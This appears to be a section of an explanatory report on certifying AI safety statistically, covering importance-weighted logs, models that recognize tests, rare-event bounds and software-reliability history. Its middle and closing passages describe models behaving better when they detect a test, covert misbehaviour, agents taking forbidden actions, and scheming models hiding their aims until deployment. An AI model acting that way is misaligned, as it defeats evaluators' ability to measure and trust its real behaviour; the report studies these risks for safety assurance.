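Suppose that at every token the old model chooses evenly between two options, while the new model favors one of them by 55 to 45. The squared ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's then averages 1.01 per token. If the log holds 10,000 responses of 100 tokens each, the effective sample size is about 3,700. If each response has 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.5. An agent that works for hours can produce far more than 1,000 tokens.

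The cap in *Conformal Policy Control* would keep the weights manageable, but only by keeping the deployed model close to the old one. Old logs are more useful for short decisions made around a model. For example, a company's software might choose at random whether to run an agent's command immediately or ask a person first. If one choice doesn't affect the outcomes of others, this is a two-action problem like dosing, and the company could use the log to certify a policy of asking less often.

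### Models that recognize tests

For long outputs, the developer usually has to run the new model in a test environment. This avoids the need for importance weights but requires assuming that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They measured accuracy by the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. These scores are somewhat biased, since the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings, apparently because of its style.

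A model that can recognize a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehavior, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

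A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse than it does in real use. Li and colleagues note that it may behave badly because it realizes that its actions have no consequences. The dangerous case for a certificate is a model that behaves better. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 0.1% of real sessions but never does so when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. In 30,000 test sessions, the developer would see about six forbidden actions. The 95% upper bound would be about 0.04%, so the agent would pass a limit of 0.05% even though its true rate is twice that limit.

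Some evaluators already withhold a verdict for this reason. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. The evaluator declined because a premise of the assessment was false, and no statistical procedure would have produced that refusal by itself.

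One remedy is to adjust the model's internal activations. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations so that it acted during a test as it did with real users. An auditor would need access to the model's internals and would need to know that the method works on models that learned this behavior in some other way. Another remedy is to take real conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write its own. This tests the new model in real situations, but it covers only one reply and none of its later consequences. Li and colleagues found that traces of the old model's style remained even after they regenerated several messages.

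### Events too rare to count

If a developer runs a model n times, independently and in realistic conditions, and the true rate of catastrophe is p, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if no catastrophe occurs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Certifying a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million runs with no catastrophe, or 4.7 million if one occurs. Even that rate may be too high, because a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 catastrophes a day.

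Importance weights make the bound looser because the developer has to multiply it by the largest possible weight. If none of the 10,000 logged meals in the dosing example led to a death, the upper bound for the target policy is 2.5 × 3/10,000, or 0.075%. Running the target policy for 10,000 meals without a death would give a bound of 0.03%.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.1 million years on one test machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines. Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough, because the remaining faults are ever rarer. In the six programs they examined, finding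 the last fault that had to be removed would alone take at least 45,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person with no prior opinion should believe. For such a person, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another t hours. A good record with earlier products adds little. If ten products from the same process all met their target, the probability that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. A developer who argues from ten safe models to an eleventh can claim at most this much confidence, since the new model may differ from the others in ways that matter.

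Later work weakened these conclusions but did not overturn them. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.1 million years. Developers can also test language models quickly by running thousands of copies at once. Three million runs would cost $30,000 for short conversations at one cent each, but $30 million for long agent tasks at $10 each.

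Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but observed that the main doubts then concern the test environment and how to decide whether each result was a failure. For a language model, these doubts correspond to the model recognizing that it is being tested and to errors in the learned cost model. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit on what an engineer can show, since that depends on the system and the available evidence.

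Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, show how to use evidence from before the test conservatively. The assessor states a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten million, and the method assumes the least favorable distribution consistent with it. With that belief, the assessor needs about 830,000 failure-free runs to reach 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 3.3 million, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the testing required. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For an AI agent, such a subsystem could be software that blocks certain commands regardless of the model's output.

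Waiting for proof of safety also has drawbacks. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list exchange, Strigini mentions a RAND report that favored adopting self-driving cars quickly, despite the difficulty of proving them safe, to reach safer roads sooner. He adds that this raises the ethics of transferring risk between present and future users. The public can learn from a certificate how large a risk the evidence allows, but deciding whether they should accept that risk also requires an ethical judgment.

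The hardest case for any such test is scheming, in which a model hides its aims so that it can pursue them later. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* argues that known methods will struggle to produce enough evidence to rule it out. The 3/n rule covers only situations like the ones in the test, so a scheming model could complete three million test runs without an event and then act when a real opportunity came. To address this risk, a safety case needs evidence that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
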